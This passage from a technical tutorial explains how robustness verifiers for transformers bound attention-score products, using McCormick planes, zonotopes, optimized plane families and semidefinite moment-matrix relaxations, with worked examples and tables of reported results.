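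Full-block multipliers also make some of the cross-product constraints unnecessary. Suppose $w_1 = zu_1$ and $w_2 = zu_2$ for the same scalar $z$ with $|z| \le r$. Setting all entries of $\Lambda$ to 1 gives $(w_1 + w_2)^2 \le r^2(u_1 + u_2)^2$. The cross-product constraint has the same right side but only $2w_1w_2$ on the left, so it is weaker by $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. It can still contribute when the monomials are $x_i^2$ and $x_jx_k$, whose sum does not factor this way.

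### The constraints on a score with two-entry vectors

A two-dimensional example shows how the constraints differ. Let $d_k = 2$, so that $s = (q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)/\sqrt2$, and let the query and the key each lie in a unit disc. The true score then ranges from −0.707 to 0.707.

As a quadratic form in the four numbers $(q_1, q_2, k_1, k_2)$, the score has eigenvalues $\pm1/(2\sqrt2)$, each twice. Its matrix therefore has rank four, so the valley constraints for rank two and three apply to the terms $q_1k_1$ and $q_2k_2$ separately but not to the score as a whole. The exception is a token that attends to itself, because its query and key are functions of the same vector and, for two-dimensional tokens, the matrix then has rank at most two. The two terms have no common factor, so there is no cross-product constraint between them.

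For the Cauchy–Schwarz constraint, the smallest ball that contains both discs has $\alpha^2 = 2$, and the constraint becomes $s^2 \le \frac14(\|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2)$. The norm bound applies with either the query or the key as the parameter. The sector constraints on the terms also apply both ways, and they limit each $|q_ik_i|$ to the smaller of $|q_i|$ and $|k_i|$. The full-block version has a separate variable for each of the four products $q_ik_j$ and also uses each vector in turn as the parameter. The table gives the largest $|s|$ that each option allows for five input pairs.

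| Query and key | True score | Cauchy–Schwarz | Norm bounds | Sector per term | Full-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both $(1, 0)$ | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| both $(0.707, 0.707)$ | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.707 |
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both $(0.1, 0)$ | 0.007 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

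Cauchy–Schwarz and the norm bounds give the correct maximum over the whole set, but they depend only on the lengths of the vectors, so a query perpendicular to its key gets the same bound as a parallel one. The sector constraints handle the perpendicular pair correctly but overestimate the score on the diagonal, where the two terms cannot both reach their separate bounds. The overestimate grows with dimension. If all the entries of two unit vectors equal $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the constraints permit $\sqrt{d_k}$ times the true score, which is a factor of 8 for the original transformer's $d_k$ of 64.

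The full-block constraints avoid both errors. With the query as parameter, the matrix of products must have the form $zk^\top$; with the key as parameter, it must have the form $qy^\top$. For nonzero vectors both can hold only if the matrix is a multiple of $qk^\top$, and the norm bounds on $z$ and $y$ limit the multiple. Together they give

$$|s| \le \frac{|q^\top k|}{\sqrt{2}\,\max(\|q\|, \|k\|)},$$

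which is exact whenever one of the vectors has length 1. The precision costs variables, $d_k^2$ products for each query–key pair. For $d_k = 64$ that is 4,096 instead of 64 separate terms or a single score.

In the last row, every option overshoots by a factor of ten. The options also permit the wrong sign because they limit only squares. For two copies of $(1, 0)$, they allow −0.707 as well as 0.707. Centring the bounding set on the nominal query fixes both problems. Suppose the query stays within 0.1 of $(1, 0)$. Then $s = k_1/\sqrt2 + \delta^\top k/\sqrt2$, where $\delta$ is the query's deviation from $(1, 0)$ and $\|\delta\| \le 0.1$, so the norm bound applies only to the second term. The score lies between 0.636 and 0.778 for the key $(1, 0)$, and between 0.064 and 0.078 for the key $(0.1, 0)$.

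## How do McCormick planes bound a product, and how well do they work on transformers?

For $q$ in $[-2, 0]$ and $k$ in $[0, 2]$, multiplying $-q \ge 0$ by $k \ge 0$ gave the bound $qk \le 0$, which the S-procedure had not produced. The McCormick relaxation multiplies each interval bound on $q$ by each interval bound on $k$ in this way, and the first verification method for transformers relied on it.

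### Four planes around one product

Let $x$ lie in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Then $x - l_x$ and $u_x - x$ are nonnegative, and so are $y - l_y$ and $u_y - y$. Multiplying one factor in $x$ by one factor in $y$ gives an inequality that holds on the whole box, for example

$$(x - l_x)(y - l_y) = xy - l_y x - l_x y + l_xl_y \ge 0.$$

If we now write $w$ for $xy$, the inequality becomes linear in $(x, y, w)$. The four possible pairs of factors give two lower and two upper planes:

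$$\begin{aligned} w &\ge l_y x + l_x y - l_xl_y, & w &\ge u_y x + u_x y - u_xu_y,\\ w &\le u_y x + l_x y - l_xu_y, & w &\le l_y x + u_x y - u_xl_y. \end{aligned}$$

For $x$ in $[1, 3]$ and $y$ in $[-2, 2]$, the lower planes for $w = xy$ are $-2x + y + 2$ and $2x + 3y - 6$, and the upper planes are $2x + y - 2$ and $-2x + 3y + 6$. At $(2, 1)$, where the product is 2, they bound $w$ between 1 and 3. At the corner $(3, 2)$, they allow only the correct value, 6.

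Rescaling makes all boxes look alike. Let $m_x$ and $m_y$ be the midpoints of the intervals and $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_y$ their half-widths, and set $s = (x - m_x)/\varepsilon_x$ and $t = (y - m_y)/\varepsilon_y$, which both range over $[-1, 1]$. Then

$$xy = m_y x + m_x y - m_xm_y + \varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y\,st.$$

Everything except the last term is affine, so the planes only have to enclose $p = st$. For this product they read

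$$|s + t| - 1 \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - |s - t|.$$

These inequalities describe a tetrahedron whose four vertices are the points $(s, t, st)$ at the corners of the square. Every point of the tetrahedron is therefore a weighted average of these vertices. Any convex set that contains all triples $(s, t, st)$ over the square must also contain their weighted averages, so the tetrahedron is the smallest such set, which is the convex hull of the product's graph over the square.

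McCormick (1976), in *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs*, constructed convex underestimates of nonconvex functions so that a search for the global minimum could discard regions that cannot contain the minimizer. *Multi-Variate McCormick Relaxations* (2012) describes his framework as a set of rules for products and compositions of functions, and derives a product rule that is at least as tight as his and often tighter. Sherali credits the closed-form envelope for a product over a rectangle to Al-Khayyal and Falk's *Jointly Constrained Biconvex Programming* (1983). The hull property was well known by the time of *Convex Hull Representations for Bounded Products of Variables*. This property depends on having no other information about the product $w$. If a certificate also bounds $w$ more tightly than the intervals imply, the hull shrinks and the four planes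 alone no longer describe it.

### The planes inside an S-procedure

As a quadratic form in $(1, x, y, w)$, the first lower plane has the matrix

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} l_xl_y & -l_y/2 & -l_x/2 & 1/2\\ -l_y/2 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -l_x/2 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1/2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

It can join the other constraints in the semidefinite program with its own nonnegative multiplier. When the goal is itself linear, the planes and interval bounds suffice without any quadratic term. In the example with $x$ in $[1, 3]$ and $y$ in $[-2, 2]$, multipliers of 1, 2 and 1 prove that $w \le 6$:

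$$6 - w = (2x + y - 2 - w) + 2(3 - x) + (2 - y).$$

For a single product, such a proof gives the exact extreme of a linear goal, because a linear function on a tetrahedron reaches its extremes at vertices, and the vertices are true products. In the opening example, one plane is $w \le 0$.

A certificate can use both the planes and the local sector constraints, since each is tighter at some points. At $(2, 0)$ the planes allow any $w$ from −2 to 2, while the sector constraint that treats $x$ as the bounded factor, $(w - 2y)^2 \le y^2$, allows only the correct value of 0. At $(3, 2)$ the planes are exact, while the same sector constraint allows any $w$ from 2 to 6.

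A gain proof can use only the McCormick planes that pass through the origin, because its goal has no constant term. Suppose the box contains the origin and the goal is $F = \rho(x^2 + y^2) - w^2 \ge 0$. The proof must show that $F$ is at least the sum of the constraints, each times a nonnegative multiplier, for all real $(x, y, w)$. At the origin, $F$ is zero and each of the four planes equals its constant, which is nonnegative. If a plane misses the origin, its constant is positive, so its multiplier must be zero. Any triple $(x, y, w)$, even one with $w \ne xy$, satisfies such a plane's constraint once we scale it close enough to the origin, so the constraint cannot exclude any ratio of output to input. A bound on signal size therefore helps a gain proof only when it enters through a constraint without a constant term.

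Some planes do pass through the origin. If $l_x = 0$, two of the four reduce to $w \ge l_yx$ and $w \le u_yx$. They still cannot enter the proof as linear terms, since close to the origin a linear term outweighs every quadratic one. But multiplying them gives

$$(w - l_yx)(u_yx - w) \ge 0,$$

which is the local sector constraint again. Attention has a natural instance of this case: a softmax weight is never negative, so its product with an entry of a value vector satisfies both planes.

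### How much the planes give away

The gap of a bound at a point is its distance from the true product. In units of $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$, the lower plane $s + t - 1$ has a gap of $(1 - s)(1 - t)$. Both factors average 1 over the square, so the mean gap is 1. The largest gap is 4, at the corner $s = t = -1$. With both lower planes, the gap is $st + 1 - |s + t|$. Since $st$ averages 0 and $|s + t|$ averages 2/3, the mean gap falls to 1/3, and the largest gap falls to 1, at the centre.

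Between these lies a smooth alternative. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, looked for the convex quadratic lower bound with the smallest mean gap. Their answer is

$$xy + \frac{\varepsilon_y}{2\varepsilon_x}(x - m_x)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon_x}{2\varepsilon_y}(y - m_y)^2 - \varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y,$$

with a mean gap of 2/3. In the rescaled variables it is $\tfrac12(s + t)^2 - 1$. Since $|s + t|$ is at most 2, half its square never exceeds $|s + t|$ itself, so the two planes together are at least as tight as the quadratic at every point.

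For $x$ in $[1, 3]$ and $y$ in $[-2, 2]$, the unit $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$ is 2. The last column of the table below gives each bound at the corner $(3, 2)$, where the product is 6.

| Lower bound | Formula in the example | Mean gap (units) | Largest gap (units) | At $(3, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plane | $-2x + y + 2$ | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Average of the two planes | $2y - 2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
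| Best convex quadratic | $xy + (x-2)^2 + y^2/4 - 2$ | 2/3 | 1 | 6 |
| Both planes | larger of $-2x + y + 2$ and $2x + 3y - 6$ | 1/3 | 1 | 6 |

No single plane has a mean gap below 1. Write a candidate lower bound as $\alpha s + \beta t - c$. Subtracting it from $st$ leaves a function that is linear in $s$ and linear in $t$, so its minimum lies at a corner and the candidate is valid if it is valid at the four corners. At $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ the product is −1, which requires $\alpha - \beta - c \le -1$ and $\beta - \alpha - c \le -1$. Adding the two gives $c \ge 1$, and $c$ is the mean gap, because $s$, $t$ and $st$ all average zero. A mean gap of exactly 1 forces $\alpha = \beta$, and the other two corners then require $|\alpha| \le 1$. The optimal planes are therefore

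$$p \ge \alpha(s + t) - 1, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The ends of this range, $\alpha = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$, are the two McCormick planes. All members of the family have the same mean gap, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### From one product to an attention layer

A score is a sum of $d_k$ products, and an attention layer is surrounded by many other operations. Bound propagation handles both the sum and the other operations by giving every signal an affine lower bound and an affine upper bound in terms of the network's input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to self-attention. Until then, it had been mostly confined to feed-forward and recurrent networks.

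Their verifier replaces each product $q_mk_m$ in a score by one lower and one upper McCormick plane, in closed form. The planes are affine in $q_m$ and $k_m$, which already have affine bounds in terms of the input. Substituting those bounds gives an affine bound on the product. The lower bound on the product uses the lower bound of $q_m$ or $k_m$ where its coefficient is positive and the upper bound where it is negative. Summing the $d_k$ bounds gives an affine bound on the score, though not the tightest one, since the separate worst cases need not occur together.

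Bounding the softmax takes three steps: an exponential, a sum, and a division treated as multiplication by a reciprocal. The weighted average of the values is another dot product, so the same planes apply. The final affine lower bound $a^\top X + b$ on the output has minimum $a^\top X_0 + b - \varepsilon\|a\|_q$ over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $X_0$, where $q$ is the dual exponent of the ball's norm $p$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

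A case with one input number shows what the substitution does. Let a perturbation $\delta$ in $[-1, 1]$ move both factors, with $x = 2 + \delta$ and $y = 2\delta$. The ranges are the familiar $[1, 3]$ and $[-2, 2]$, and the true product, $4\delta + 2\delta^2$, is never below −2. The plane $-2x + y + 2$ becomes

$$-2(2 + \delta) + 2\delta + 2 = -2.$$

The two $\delta$ terms cancel, and the bound is exact. Interval bound propagation, a simpler method that keeps only a numerical range for each signal, does not track the dependence between $x$ and $y$, so it gives only $w \ge -6$.

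The losses compound over layers. Shi and colleagues tested classifiers with up to three layers on two sentiment datasets, Yelp and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and let one word's embedding vary within a ball. For one-layer Yelp models and the $\ell_2$ norm, they certified an average radius of 0.483, against 0.00031 with interval propagation. With three layers, the figures were 0.072 and $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest single-word substitution that changed the predicted label. The certified radius was 48% of that distance for one layer and 7% for three. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap, because a perturbation that corresponds to no word might change the label at a shorter distance. The models were easier to certify than standard transformers because their layer normalization left out the variance terms.

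The direction of propagation also affects tightness and speed. A backward pass starts from a value late in the network and substitutes the bounds of earlier layers one after another. This gives tight bounds but requires tracking every pair of positions in attention. A forward pass keeps bounds in terms of the perturbed words only. On small Yelp models, a fully backward pass took 140 seconds and certified an average $\ell_2$ radius of 0.947. Switching to a forward pass only inside attention took 26 seconds and certified 0.946, while a fully forward pass took 12 seconds and certified 0.599.

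### The zonotope product

A zonotope keeps track of shared causes in another way. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a sequence of affine forms with common generators, which are variables that each range over $[-1, 1]$. Two signals that depend on the same perturbation contain the same generator, so adding them loses nothing. Multiplication does lose something, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) points out. For

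$$x = m_x + \sum_i a_ie_i, \qquad y = m_y + \sum_j b_je_j,$$

the product contains the terms $a_ib_je_ie_j$, which are not affine. The usual remedy is to keep the affine part, enclose the sum of the remaining terms in an interval, and represent that interval with a new generator.

Since $\sum|a_i| = \varepsilon_x$ and $\sum|b_j| = \varepsilon_y$, the sum of these terms is at most $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$ in magnitude. An enclosure of that size gives the same lower bound as the average of the two McCormick planes, $\alpha = 0$. Shared generators can tighten this bound because the square of a generator is never negative. In the example with one perturbation, the leftover term $2\delta^2$ lies between 0 and 2, so the zonotope gives $w = 4\delta + 1 + e$ with a new generator $e$, and a minimum of −4. This is tighter than the −6 from the average plane but looser than the exact minimum of −2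 from the plane $-2x + y + 2$. A zonotope must use the same slope for its upper and lower bounds, whereas McCormick planes can use different ones.

In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced a multi-norm zonotope with its own rules for the dot product and softmax and support for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls. They reported average certified radii 28 times larger than the state of the art, and certified long word sequences in which an attacker may replace every word with a synonym. Huang and colleagues credit the method with better efficiency, but not better verification results, than backward propagation. The two claims may rest on different baselines, since Shi and colleagues described both a fully backward version and a faster combined one.

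### Fitting the plane to the proof

Shi and colleagues fixed $\alpha = -1$ for every lower bound. Whether that choice is good depends on how the rest of the network uses the product. A transformer adds a layer's input back to its output, so the quantity to certify might be $w - 4\delta$ or $w - 8\delta$ instead of $w$. In the example with $x = 2 + \delta$ and $y = 2\delta$, the family of planes becomes $w \ge (4 + 4\alpha)\delta - 2$, and the certified minimum varies as follows.

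| Quantity | True minimum | $\alpha = -1$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | −2 | −2 | −6 | −10 |
| $w - 4\delta$ | 0 | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| $w - 8\delta$ | −2 | −10 | −6 | −2 |

All three planes have the same mean gap over the box, yet each is best for one row and clearly worse for another. The mean gap weights every point of the box equally, but the perturbation reaches only a diagonal of the box, and the certificate depends on the bound at the worst point of that diagonal.

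Huang and colleagues make a similar argument for whole networks. Let $X^*$ be the input in the permitted set at which the correct label's lead is smallest. The proof succeeds if the certified lead at $X^*$ is positive, so the gap elsewhere doesn't matter as long as the bound does not fall below zero there. Since $X^*$ is not known in advance, they keep the planes adjustable and use an optimizer to raise the certified lead directly.

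They tried two adjustable families. One consists of the interpolated planes $\alpha(s + t) - 1$, with a separate $\alpha$ for each lower and upper bound. The other consists of tangent planes to the best convex quadratic. A tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so every tangent is a valid lower bound on the product, and the optimizer can move the point of contact $(s_0, t_0)$. With $r = s_0 + t_0$, the tangent is

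$$p \ge r(s + t) - 1 - \tfrac12r^2.$$

For $|r| \le 1$, this tangent plane is the interpolated plane with $\alpha = r$, lowered by $r^2/2$. In the example, the tangent at $(2.5, 1)$ is $2x + 3y - 7$, one less than the McCormick plane. For larger $|r|$, the McCormick plane of the same sign lies on or above the tangent throughout the box. So for every tangent, some interpolated plane is at least as good everywhere on the box, and the tangent family does not contain the planes that Shi and colleagues used.

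A sigmoid keeps each parameter within its range, and gradient descent adjusts them through the backward pass. In the first attention layer, queries and keys are exact affine functions of the input. If the goal is affine in the products of a single such layer, then by the minimax theorem the best $\alpha$ gives the same bound as using both planes of each product at once. In deeper networks, the parameters of different layers multiply one another, and gradient descent can stop at a poor solution.

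The experiments followed the design of Shi and colleagues, with BERT-like classifiers of one to three attention layers, four heads and hidden sizes of 256 and 512. The verifier perturbed one token at a time, in 60 sentence–position pairs from Yelp and 50 from SST. A binary search found the largest radius the verifier could certify. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ radii.

| Model | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes | Gain from interpolation |
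|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

Interpolation has the highest average in every row, and also for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, while the tangent planes sometimes do worse than the fixed ones. On three-layer Yelp, interpolation gave the largest radius in 58 of 60 pairs for each norm. But the gains are small, averaging at most about 10% in any setting (for $\ell_1$ on one-layer Yelp). The paper's introduction also claims to verify 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot, but the experiments section makes the weaker claim of better performance than the baseline in more than 85% of cases.

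Checking a single radius on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds with the optimized bounds, compared with up to 21 seconds with the fixed planes, and the binary search needs about 15 such checks. Huang and colleagues also measured the ranges of the dot products at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3. The optimized bounds gave narrower ranges than the fixed planes, and the advantage grew from layer to layer.

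Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the interpolated family from another direction. Carrying both lower planes through the network would make the number of pieces grow exponentially with each operation. They therefore write the larger of two planes $P_1$ and $P_2$ as

$$\max(P_1, P_2) = P_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(P_2 - P_1),$$

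and use the standard lower bound $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha'z$ with $\alpha'$ between 0 and 1. The result is $(1 - \alpha')P_1 + \alpha'P_2$, the same planes with $\alpha = 2\alpha' - 1$. The benefit of the detour is that decades-old questions about products turn into a question about ReLUs, for which verifiers already have well-tested answers.

One answer is a quick rule that picks $P_1$ or $P_2$ according to whether $P_2 - P_1$ extends further below or above zero. Over the full box, however, this difference ranges from −4 to 4 units, so the paper's interval formulas always produce a tie. The rule can distinguish between the planes only if the verifier has a tighter range for the difference. The other answer is to optimize every $\alpha'$ by gradient descent, as Huang and colleagues do.

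Liu and colleagues tested both methods on deeper models, with up to six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. They ran 140 tasks on each of ten models, perturbing one word in the $\ell_1$ norm. On one-layer models, the methods performed about as well as the fixed planes. The optimized version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the fixed planes did on six-layer models, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. These are best cases, not averages, but they fit the finding that the choice of plane matters more as depth increases. In one task the optimized version did worse than the fixed planes. It was also 33 to 97 times slower across the ten models, averaging 974 seconds per task on six-layer SST models, compared with 11 for the fixed planes.

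## What does lifting to a moment matrix add for attention scores?

Bound propagation bounds each of the $d_k$ products in a score separately and adds up the bounds, whereas lifting bounds all the products of a query–key pair together. Lifting replaces each product with a new variable and links these variables by requiring the moment matrix that contains them to be positive semidefinite. In a preprint, Ataei certifies a whole attention head this way and proves where every efficient method must fail.

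### The score as a function of two perturbations

Let the query token be $\bar z_i + Bu$ and the key token $\bar z_j + B'u'$, where the bars mark nominal values and the perturbations $u$ and $u'$ lie in balls of radius $\rho$ and $\rho'$. The matrices $B$ and $B'$ turn the balls into ellipsoids where needed. Ataei applies the weight matrices transposed, with $q = W_Q^\top z_i$ and $k = W_K^\top z_j$, so the score is $z_i^\top Mz_j$ with $M = W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$. The earlier expansion around the nominal tokens becomes

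$$s(u,u') = s_0 + p^\top u + p'^\top u' + u^\top Qu', \qquad Q = B^\top MB',$$

where $s_0 = \bar z_i^\top M\bar z_j$, $p = B^\top M\bar z_j$ and $p' = B'^\top M^\top\bar z_i$. Biases fit the same form once every token has an extra entry equal to 1.

To make the bilinear term linear, collect all products of the entries of $(1, u, u')$ in the moment matrix

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \bar u^\top & \bar u'^\top\\ \bar u & Y_{uu} & Y_{uu'}\\ \bar u' & Y_{uu'}^\top & Y_{u'u'} \end{bmatrix}.$$

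For an actual input, $\bar u = u$, $Y_{uu'} = uu'^\top$ and so on, which makes $X$ positive semidefinite with rank one. The rank condition is not convex. The Shor relaxation drops it and solves

$$\max_X\; s_0 + p^\top\bar u + p'^\top\bar u' + \langle Q, Y_{uu'}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad X \succeq 0,\;\; \operatorname{tr}Y_{uu} \le \rho^2,\;\; \operatorname{tr}Y_{u'u'} \le \rho'^2,$$

where $\langle Q, Y\rangle$ is the sum of the entrywise products. Every permitted input gives a feasible $X$, so the optimal value is an upper bound on the score. A lower bound comes from maximizing $-s$.

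In GPT-2 small, token vectors have 768 entries, but a head's scores depend on them only through queries and keys of length 64. The moment matrix therefore needs only $1 + 64 + 64 = 129$ rows. Its block $Y_{uu'}$ holds 4,096 products, as many as the full-block constraints use for one query–key pair.

Each feasible matrix lists the means and mean products of some random pair $(u, u')$, so the relaxation maximizes the average score over probability distributions. The ball constraints need to hold only on average, so some of the probability may lie outside the balls.

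The earlier example with $q$ in $[-2, 0]$ and $k$ in $[0, 2]$ shows the effect. Writing $q = -1 + u$ and $k = 1 + u'$, with $u$ and $u'$ in $[-1, 1]$, turns the product into $-1 + u - u' + uu'$. The two points outside the box that limited the S-procedure to a bound of 0.5 are now $(1.366, 0.366)$ and $(-0.366, -1.366)$. Giving each a probability of one half yields

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & -0.5\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5 & 1\end{bmatrix},$$

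a feasible matrix of rank two with a score of $-1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$. The true maximum is 0.

### The same bound from the other side

It is no coincidence that both methods give 0.5. An S-procedure proof of $s \le \gamma$ consists of multipliers $\lambda, \lambda' \ge 0$ for which

$$\gamma - s(u,u') - \lambda(\rho^2 - \|u\|^2) - \lambda'(\rho'^2 - \|u'\|^2) \ge 0$$

for all $u$ and $u'$. Averaging this inequality over the distribution behind any feasible $X$ shows that the lifted score is at most $\gamma$. So every S-procedure bound is at least as large as every lifted score. The best values on the two sides coincide whenever both balls have positive radius, because the constraints then leave room for a positive definite $X$, and this rules out a gap between the two programs. The S-procedure and the Shor relaxation are dual to each other.

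Lifting alone therefore gives no better bound than the S-procedure, but its solution provides extra information. If the optimal matrix has rank one, it contains an input that attains the bound. If it has higher rank, its entries show which relations between products the relaxation does not enforce.

The dual problem matters for the validity of the certificate because a solver stops at an approximate solution, and its reported value can lie below the true maximum. In a preliminary run on synthetic heads, Ataei found that the reported value was lower than a value attained by an actual input in 230 of 60,154 semidefinite programs, by up to 0.00066. The solver's dual multipliers can be used to correct this. If the matrix that should be positive semidefinite has a slightly negative smallest eigenvalue, the resulting error is at most that eigenvalue's magnitude times the trace of $X$, which is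 itself at most $1 + \rho^2 + \rho'^2$. Adding this error bound to $\gamma$ gives a valid bound. Ataei uses a refined version of this correction with an allowance for rounding errors, but concedes that the allowance is not a rigorous proof of the kind interval arithmetic would give.

The correction can also serve as the objective. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) rewrites the dual as a maximum-eigenvalue problem in which the multipliers have only interval constraints. This works for any quadratic objective with quadratic constraints, including an attention score over two balls. The paper's experiments covered image classifiers and the decoder of a variational autoencoder, but not attention.

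### Multiplying constraints

To improve on the S-procedure, the relaxation needs constraints that exclude the spurious matrices. The reformulation–linearization technique (RLT) produces them by multiplying two valid inequalities and replacing each product of variables with its entry in $X$. In the example, the McCormick plane that the S-procedure missed becomes

$$1 - \bar u + \bar u' - Y_{uu'} \ge 0.$$

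The rank-two matrix above makes the left side $-0.5$, so this constraint excludes it and lowers the bound to 0.

Balls need a different product, because $\|u\| \le \rho$ is not a linear inequality. It is, however, equivalent to

$$A(u,\rho) = \begin{bmatrix} \rho I & u\\ u^\top & \rho\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The Kronecker product of two matrices multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and it is positive semidefinite if both factors are. The entries of $A(u,\rho)\otimes A(u',\rho')$ are at most bilinear in $u$ and $u'$, so they become linear in $X$, and the positive semidefinite condition carries over. When $u$ and $u'$ are single numbers in $[-1, 1]$, the eigenvalues of the lifted product are

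$$1 \pm \bar u \pm' \bar u' + (\pm)(\pm')\,Y_{uu'},$$

one for each choice of the two signs. Requiring all four to be nonnegative reproduces the McCormick planes. The Kronecker constraint thus extends the planes to balls, but for queries and keys of length 64 it needs a matrix with $65^2 = 4{,}225$ rows instead of 129.

Kılınç-Karzan and Sun (2024), in *On the strength of Burer's lifted convex relaxation to quadratic programming*, studied a less computationally demanding alternative for one vector $x$ that must lie in several balls. Burer's relaxation adds a variable for $\|x\|^2$, which enlarges the moment matrix by one row. They proved that this relaxation implies all the Kronecker constraints. For two balls, a slightly modified version of the relaxation is exact, but the modification does not generalize to three or more. The result could help with a token that attends to itself, if that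 token is known to lie in two different balls. It does not transfer to a separate query and key, because each ball then constrains only one of the two vectors.

### Where the score bound is exact

A token's attention score with itself is a quadratic function of a single perturbation in one ball, so the Shor bound on it is exact by the S-lemma.

For a separate query and key without linear terms, the S-procedure already gave the exact maximum, $\rho\rho'\|Q\|$. To see directly that no moment matrix exceeds it, take any matrix $V$ with $\|V\| \le 1$ and any $t > 0$. The matrix

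$$\begin{bmatrix} tI & -V\\ -V^\top & t^{-1}I\end{bmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite, so its inner product with the corresponding blocks of $X$ is nonnegative:

$$2\langle V, Y_{uu'}\rangle \le t\operatorname{tr}Y_{uu} + t^{-1}\operatorname{tr}Y_{u'u'} \le t\rho^2 + t^{-1}\rho'^2.$$

With $t = \rho'/\rho$ the right side is $2\rho\rho'$. The nuclear norm of $Y_{uu'}$, the sum of its singular values, is the largest value of $\langle V, Y_{uu'}\rangle$ over all such $V$, so it is at most $\rho\rho'$. Setting $V = Q/\|Q\|$ gives $\langle Q, Y_{uu'}\rangle \le \rho\rho'\|Q\|$. The relaxation may mix several singular directions, but its maximum is no larger than the value from using only the best one.

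The situation is different for boxes, where every entry of $u$ and $u'$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. The largest value of $u^\top Qu'$ is then the infinity-to-one norm of $Q$, reached at a point where every entry is $\pm1$. The relaxation requires each diagonal entry of $Y_{uu}$ and $Y_{u'u'}$ to be at most 1. Since the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are inner products of vectors, the relaxation replaces each number $u_k$ or $u'_l$ with a vector of length at most 1 and each product with an inner product.

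The smallest interesting case is

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{bmatrix}.$$

When the entries of $u$ and $u'$ are signs, $u^\top Qu'$ is at most $|u'_1 + u'_2| + |u'_1 - u'_2| = 2$. The Shor relaxation replaces the signs with unit vectors, which raises the maximum to $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, reached when the vectors for $u'_1$ and $u'_2$ are perpendicular. Bounding the four products separately with McCormick planes gives 4. Adding these planes to the Shor relaxation does not lower its bound of 2.83, because its solution has $\bar u = \bar u' = 0$, where the planes allow each product to take any value between −1 and 1.

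Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that, for a matrix $Q$ of any size, the value with vectors is at most $K_G$ times the value with signs, where the constant $K_G$ lies between 1.676 and 1.783. Separate planes have no such guarantee. For example, let $Q$ be Sylvester's 64-by-64 matrix, whose entries are $\pm1$ and whose rows are perpendicular. The moment matrix gives an upper bound of 512, which is the true maximum, while the planes give 4,096, one unit for each entry.

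Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, also replaces numbers with vectors to analyse ReLU networks. For the version of the attack problem that the paper analyses, the semidefinite relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions but usually loose for several. A good bound on a single operation therefore does not guarantee a good bound on a deep network.

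### The effect of the linear terms

A real score has linear terms, because the nominal query and key are not zero. The example with two intervals has the form $t(u - u') + uu'$ once the constant is gone, with $t = 1$. Varying $t$ shows when the linear terms matter. The true maximum over $|u|, |u'| \le 1$ is the larger of 1 and $2t - 1$. The Shor bound is $1 + t^2/2$ for $t \le 2$, with the proof

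$$1 + \tfrac12t^2 - t(u-u') - uu' = \tfrac12(1-u^2) + \tfrac12(1-u'^2) + \tfrac12(u-u'-t)^2,$$

and it equals the true maximum for $t \ge 2$. The last column of the table bounds each of the three terms on its own.

| $t$ | True maximum | Shor bound | Terms bounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.125 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
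| 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The bound is exact when the linear terms are zero or large, and loose in between. For small perturbations, the linear terms outweigh the bilinear term, so the bound is exact for every sufficiently small perturbation in this family.

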